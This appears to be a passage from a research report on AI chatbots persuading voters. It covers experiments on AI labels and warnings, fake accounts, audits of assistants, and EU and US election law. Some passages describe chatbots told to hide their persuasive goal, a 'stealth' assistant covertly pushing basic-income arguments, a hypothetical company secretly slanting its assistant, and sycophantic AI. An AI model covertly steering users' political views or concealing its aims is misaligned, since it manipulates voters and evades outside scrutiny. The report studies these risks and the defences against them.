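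The transfer argument therefore needs something more before it can condemn a chatbot. There are several candidates.

**Concealment.** If Dana knows that Okafor's supporters chose the three facts, she can allow for the likelihood that Reed's supporters would have three of their own. She has no reason to do so if she thinks the bot is neutral, so concealment makes one-sided evidence more misleading. But concealment can't be the only problem, since hidden arguments moved people far less than open ones in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

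A false claim damages a voter's agency directly because she then bases her choice on something untrue, and people seldom notice a chatbot's errors. Selective truth is harder to judge. David Rand warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", but every campaign leaflet leaves things out. An omission matters most when the missing fact would have changed the voter's mind and she is unlikely to learn it elsewhere.

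A chatbot can keep answering a voter's objections for as long as she raises them. In their 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Perhaps some people gave in because the long, instant replies left them no time to think. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did, which is weak evidence that people weren't simply overwhelmed. Because the chatbot keeps answering, a voter can also ask about whatever worries her, which can help her decide for herself.

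Reed's campaign can see an Okafor advertisement and respond to it. It can't see what the bot told Dana, so it can't correct an error or add what the bot left out. McKenna discusses John Stuart Mill's argument that people who know only their own side of a question don't properly understand even that side. The other side's inability to reply seems to be the clearest difference between a chatbot and an advertisement, though doorstep canvassing is private too. Dana will also hear something from Reed's campaign before she votes, even if it doesn't address what the bot said.

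McKenna's main concern is that a few companies could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", even if AI gives people honest arguments. AI can produce far more arguments than people can, and few companies can afford to build leading models. Open-weight models make it easier for others to produce arguments, but don't give them an audience. *Artificial Influence* (2023) similarly warns that if companies sell AI persuasion as a service, a buyer might need only money to persuade large audiences.

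Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies building the models could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Giving every campaign equal access to the models wouldn't remove that power. The power would come close to what Pettit calls domination if voters had few other sources of information and no way to check it.

### What a ruling group might do with cheap persuasion

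*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that can pay to change public opinion. The group needs a majority to enact its policy and gains a benefit H if it succeeds. The more opinions it changes, the more each additional change costs. If the group has no future decisions to plan for, it will pay for a majority as long as the total cost is no more than H.

As a made-up example, suppose that changing the opinion of x percentage points of the public costs H × (x ÷ 10)². The group will pay up to H, which buys a shift of 10 points, so it can profitably win a majority if it starts with at least 40% support. If AI cuts this cost to a quarter, the limit doubles to 20 points and 30% support is enough. Cheaper persuasion would then let the group enact policies that were previously too unpopular.

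When the group does plan for the future, any change it makes moves the public towards an even split, because the group may want a different policy later and a divided public takes little persuasion to swing either way. If two opposed groups alternate in power, each also has a reason to push opinion far enough to its own side that the rival can't easily win it back. Competition can therefore make society less divided, but it doesn't necessarily give control back to voters.

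In the model, opinion stays where the last group left it, whereas most of the measured effects of AI persuasion fade within months. A group in the model can also buy as much persuasion as it can afford, but real campaigns struggle to get voters into conversations however much they spend. The model describes what a ruling group would want to do if it had much better tools than campaigns have now.

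### The case that persuasion helps voters

In the December 2025 newsletter essay *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers it good news that chatbots persuade people mainly with facts and arguments. People ought to change their minds when they hear good evidence. If they never did, campaigns would be pointless and voters couldn't correct their mistakes.

Stafford adds that voters in a campaign also hear from the other side, and that whatever led them to their original views will still be there after the chat ends. People have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, but this hasn't let them make readers believe whatever they want. If chatbots often mislead people, Stafford expects people to trust them less and so be less persuaded by them.

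A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* suggested in the peer review file that readers might find the results mildly reassuring, since the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate, while voters' other sources include cable news personalities, social media and misinformed friends. Chatbots could make accurate information easier to get for people who pay little attention to politics. Those people have the most to gain because they now vote with the least information.

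McKenna also argues that it can be rational to be persuaded by AI. Someone who hears good arguments from a chatbot, thinks about them and changes their mind is responding to evidence. McKenna doubts that AI will become much more persuasive than people, because humans are good at noticing when someone may not have their interests at heart. The debate experiments have since weakened that prediction for written conversations, but they don't affect the point about rationality. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents.

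This argument is strong for a council election like Dana's. Without the bot, she might have voted by party or not at all, and she learned something true from it about an issue she cares about. If Reed's supporters had a bot too, she could hear both sides in 20 minutes.

Stafford's argument about trust is less convincing. People stop trusting a source only if they discover its errors. That could happen to a large company's assistant, because journalists and competitors test it constantly. It probably won't happen to a campaign bot that runs for twelve days and then disappears.

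### Which facts would decide between them

The most useful experiment would have each voter talk with a bot for candidate A and a bot for candidate B in random order, then test whether the order affected their final choice. If it didn't, one-sided persuasion would be much less worrying wherever both campaigns can reach voters. If the first bot kept a lasting advantage, the campaign that reached voters first would be making part of the decision for them.

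Researchers could reveal who had instructed the bot and what it had left out, then ask people to reconsider. If most people kept their new opinion and could explain why, that opinion would probably reflect their own reasons. Asking only whether they were happy with the conversation would be a poor test, because voters can be happy with a conversation that took the decision away from them.

A study testing whether chatbots inform voters would need to compare them with the sources they replace. Voters who had talked with a partisan bot should know more facts, including facts that favour the candidate the bot opposes, than similar voters who had spent the same time on social media or reading campaign leaflets. If they knew more about only one side, the bot would have informed them without making them much better able to choose.

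Worries about scale depend on how much of voters' political information comes from one operator, and how easily voters could notice a slant and switch to another source. Persuasion experiments can't measure either of these. Even if every conversation passed the other tests, voters who relied on a single assistant would still depend on its operator's restraint.

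## What weakens AI persuasion of voters, and at which link?

Telling voters that a chatbot is trying to persuade them cuts its effect by roughly a quarter to a half. Current laws mainly require political chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which makes almost no difference on its own. Other measures act earlier in the chain, on the senders or on the accounts and phone lines that carry their messages. Most of these target fakes and hidden sponsors, so they barely affect a campaign that gives its name and argues one side with true statements.

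### Why an AI label does so little

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. On average, the message raised support by 9.74 points out of 100. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further than those who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. Nearly everyone believed the AI label, so disbelief can't explain why it had no detectable effect.

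An AI label gives people even less new information in a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot used the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. It moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label in the EU's design. About 98% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI even without a label, and nearly a third of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing one.

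Labels may matter more on video, where viewers often can't tell what is fake. In a study described by FiftyPlusOne, the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, an industry body, added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos. Viewers trusted the labelled videos less and were less receptive to their message. This effect would weaken a deepfake, but it could also weaken real footage labelled by mistake. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also warns that labels may lead people to distrust accurate information. In its experiment, which used a nationally representative sample, labels lowered how accurate people thought the content was but had little effect on how persuasive it was.

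### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take, how it would argue and that it must hide its goal. The chatbot moved this group 6.3 points, half as far as it moved people who saw no label. The reduction was about the same whether or not people already leaned towards the policy.

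The extra information caused the drop, because nothing else differed, but the experiment can't show which part of it mattered. People may have reacted mainly to the order to conceal the goal. If so, an honest campaign that disclosed its instructions would lose less of its effect.

A warning can also work without any information about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence lesson on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The lesson explained that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may stress one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing with GPT-4.1, or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against their view unless they had started near the middle of the scale.

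The researchers estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%, when the percentage reductions are averaged across issues. In points, the warnings reduced an average change of 8.42 by 2.06, or about a quarter. The two results differ because the chatbots moved people much further on some issues than on others, so the size of the protection is less certain than the margin of error suggests. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue gave them no detectable extra protection.

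DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether warnings about political bias make ChatGPT less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one claim about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation, one group read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Another group read the same text plus true statements about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to mind more.

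Agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 after the shorter warning, and by 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning thus reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. People who had read it wrote more and argued more, so they seem to have resisted the chatbot rather than ignored it.

Another group read that AI systems may still be biased, in no particular direction, despite their developers' efforts. This warning had no detectable effect. It is similar to the lesson that worked for Orchinik and Rand, but it describes bias as a flaw, while people given their lesson learned that somebody may have told the model to persuade them.

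| What people learned beforehand | Change in the chatbot's or message's effect |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | None detectable |
| The chatbot is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | None detectable |
| AI can be biased in some direction (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | None detectable |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 23% to 28% smaller |
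| Language models can be told to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | About 25% to 50% smaller |
| This chatbot's goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 50% smaller |

The bias result may be an underestimate. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who agreed with a false statement, and some would have agreed less when asked again anyway. If this accounted for a quarter of the 1.20-point change, the longer message would have cut the real persuasion by about 38%.

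### What warnings cost

In the bias experiment, ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the economists' consensus without making anything up, so the warning protected mistaken beliefs. Among people who got no warning, 34.4% abandoned the false belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the longer warning. It also slightly reduced readers' trust in chatbots generally (by 0.10 standard deviations) and their willingness to let an AI challenge their views again (by 0.20).

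Any campaigner can give that warning. If Reed's supporters heard about the Okafor bot, they could say that a left-wing company had built it. People like Dana might then discount its claims about the night bus, even though they are true.

Orchinik and Rand's lesson did not detectably reduce trust in AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, and the margin of error includes zero. But they tested the lesson only on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They didn't test whether it makes people resist a chatbot correcting a falsehood, and they list helpful persuasion as a subject for later work.

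Warnings may also fail against an AI that agrees with people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers told some of their 2,610 participants that the AI they were using was sycophantic, meaning it tends to flatter and agree. Those participants trusted it less and thought it less objective, but it influenced them just as much. The test wasn't about politics, but it suggests that a warning helps voters less when a chatbot confirms their opinion than when it contradicts them.

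All these warnings came immediately before the conversation. Nobody has shown that a warning still protects voters two months later, and people might stop noticing a message they see every day. An influence actor also has little reason to show a warning. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties against it. Schools and election offices could teach the general lesson without the actor's cooperation, but somebody would have to make a campaign reveal its instructions.

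### Fake accounts, calls and texts

Platforms can act on the channel by removing the accounts that spread a message. Speed matters most for a single viral item. For instance, the accusation in the false Talarico video had spread widely by the time X suspended the account behind it.

Removing accounts should do more damage to operations that rely on long-lived personas. Ten fake neighbours on Dana's local forum need months of ordinary chatter before anyone trusts them. If the forum notices and bans them, their replacements start as strangers. AI makes the chatter easier to write, but building trust still takes months. None of this affects the Okafor bot, which uses one real account and its own name.

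Phone calls face stricter rules than texts. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. A campaign therefore generally needs someone's consent before calling their mobile phone with an AI voice. The rule applies to truthful calls too, so it would seriously limit the use of AI agents to phone voters and argue with them.

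It doesn't cover texts, because they don't use a voice. The same 1991 law does restrict texts from an autodialler, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. Campaigns usually text from voter lists, so most of their texts fall outside the restriction. Chatbots that text, like the one in Wisconsin, aren't covered by the strongest American rule on automated contact.

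A few states have partly filled the gap. According to Javaid, campaigns in North Dakota and California must say in their first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering its own rule in July 2026. The British results suggest that this disclosure won't make the conversation less persuasive. It could still matter if it changes how many people reply, but nobody seems to have measured that in a randomised test.

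### Asking chatbots the same questions every week

A company that secretly slanted its assistant would leave no fake accounts to remove. Outsiders could still detect the slant by repeatedly asking the assistant the same political questions and looking for changes in its answers. Most published audits used different questions each time, so they can't show such changes.

Detecting a slant is much easier than detecting its effect on an election. Suppose an assistant that used to recommend each of two candidates half the time starts recommending one of them 55% of the time. By the formula for turnout experiments, auditors would need about 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it to detect the change. At 5 cents each, the cost of running Chen and colleagues' chatbot, the answers would total $160. Detecting a half-point shift in votes would take more than 150,000 voters in each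 group.

Hidden arguments are harder to find because the auditor has to guess the subject. The stealth assistant that Velez and colleagues built brought up basic income in 11% of the conversations that gave it an opening. If an honest assistant did so in 1%, an auditor could probably detect the difference with fewer than 100 such conversations with each. But an auditor checking for bias on immigration or abortion would have missed the basic income arguments.

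Audits have other limits. Assistants that remember their users may answer a long-time customer differently from a tester's new account. Companies also update their models often, so a change in the answers may be accidental. And an audit protects people only once journalists report it and users or regulators respond. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* gives some reason to think they would respond. It concludes that a company needs overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect, and that overt persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

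### What EU law requires

The European Union has four sets of rules that bear on political chatbots. The dates below reflect the changes that took effect in July 2026.

| Rule | What it would mean for a campaign chatbot | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative AI | Nothing, unless the chatbot distorts people's decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Political advertising regulation | Paid advertisements for it need a label and a named sponsor | 10 October 2025 |
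| AI transparency duties | It must tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules | Risk assessment and human oversight | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

The ban is the hardest to apply, although it sounds the most relevant. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists its conditions, all of which must hold. An AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidance on the ban describes harm as physical, psychological or financial, and a manipulated vote for a council candidate is not obviously any of these.

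The Commission also exempts "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarises as appealing to reason and emotion while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. A bot that hid its goal wouldn't meet that description, but the ban would apply only if it also caused significant harm. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under any of the AI Act's prohibitions.

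The political advertising regulation comes closer to what worked in the warning experiments. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* lists what an advertisement must show, including who paid for it, how much it cost and any audience it targeted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, so the paid post that led Dana to the bot would need a label, but the conversation probably would not. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), the regulation applies whatever the medium, so a regulator might try to extend it to chatbots.

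The largest effect of the EU's political advertising regulation on chatbots may be indirect. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in 2025 rather than comply, so European campaigns can no longer use Meta advertisements to recruit people to talk with a bot, as Chen and colleagues did.

The transparency duties are the most recent to apply and, for conversations, probably the least protective. They require a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but telling people this made no difference in Britain. Separate duties cover deepfakes and unreviewed AI-written text on matters of public interest. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that a deepfake means images, audio or video, so a typed argument can't be one.

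The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote. In May 2026 the Commission published its interpretation of this entry in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a chatbot that talks with voters to win support for a candidate counts as high-risk, regardless of who runs it or whether it works. The entry also covers local elections, so it would include a European version of the Okafor bot. It would also include an AI tool that matches voters with parties, but not software that only drafts slogans for a party to review and send.

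The provider of a high-risk system would have to assess the risks before launch and arrange human oversight, but could then legally use the system to persuade people. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed these rules because the technical standards weren't ready. Systems already on the market when the rules begin don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly, so a company that launched a campaign chatbot in November 2027 might avoid the duties for years.

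The category depends on what the provider intends. A general assistant stays outside it if it has enough safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy, which analysed the draft in *Intentionality Unlocked*, welcomes the implication that an assistant without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool, but complains that the Commission never states this as a clear rule. An assistant that recommended a mayoral candidate by name, as Claude did in Los Angeles, could fall within the category. A company that secretly slanted its assistant would be unlikely to declare that it intended to influence elections, so regulators would have to prove it, perhaps with the kind of audit described above. The Commission was due to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

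### American law and the free-speech objection

By June 2026 at least 29 US states had passed laws on AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne. Most require a label on material that shows a candidate doing or saying something they didn't. Many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and often only if the maker meant to harm a candidate. These laws could cover the video of Talarico in a dress. They don't cover a chatbot that argues in text, even if half its claims about a candidate's record are wrong, because it doesn't produce a fake picture or recording.

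Enforcement is weak even for the material they do cover. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) describes three ways to find out whether a campaign used AI: its own labels, outside records such as spending reports, and detection software. Campaigns often leave the labels off. Their spending reports may lump AI with other software, and a campaign that used a free tool has nothing to report. Detection software can examine only public material, so it can't check private conversations.

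Courts have struck down some of the strictest laws. In 2024 California passed two laws, one banning deceptive AI-made election material for several months around a vote and the other ordering large platforms to remove some of it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and the platform X joined the challenge. In August 2025 the federal judge John Mendez struck down both laws, finding that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the order to platforms conflicted with a federal law that protects them from liability for what users post.

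The free-speech objection is stronger against rules on chatbots than against rules on deepfakes. American courts protect political argument more than almost any other speech. They uphold a law that restricts it because of its content only if the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Falsehood alone doesn't remove the protection, and most of what a persuasive chatbot writes is true. Even if the chatbot has no right to speak, the campaign that instructs it does, and voters have a right to hear the campaign's case. A practical worry is that the officials who would decide which persuasion is manipulative also have to win elections.

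Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court. Even in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that let corporations spend on elections, the Supreme Court upheld the requirement that political advertisers identify themselves. A state could probably require a chatbot to name its sponsor. Requiring a campaign to show voters the system prompt would be harder to defend, because that reveals its strategy. The campaign could also argue that the more effective a warning is, the more it penalizes speech. In the British experiment, the disclosure halved the campaign's persuasive effect and made people think worse of it. Mendez had objected in an earlier ruling that California's required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

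In the same ruling, Mendez preferred the older remedy of answering bad speech with more speech. Harris's supporters could do that, because millions had seen the parody and anyone could check what it said. To answer the Okafor bot, Reed's campaign would need to know what it told Dana, and no American rule described here would require anyone to show them.
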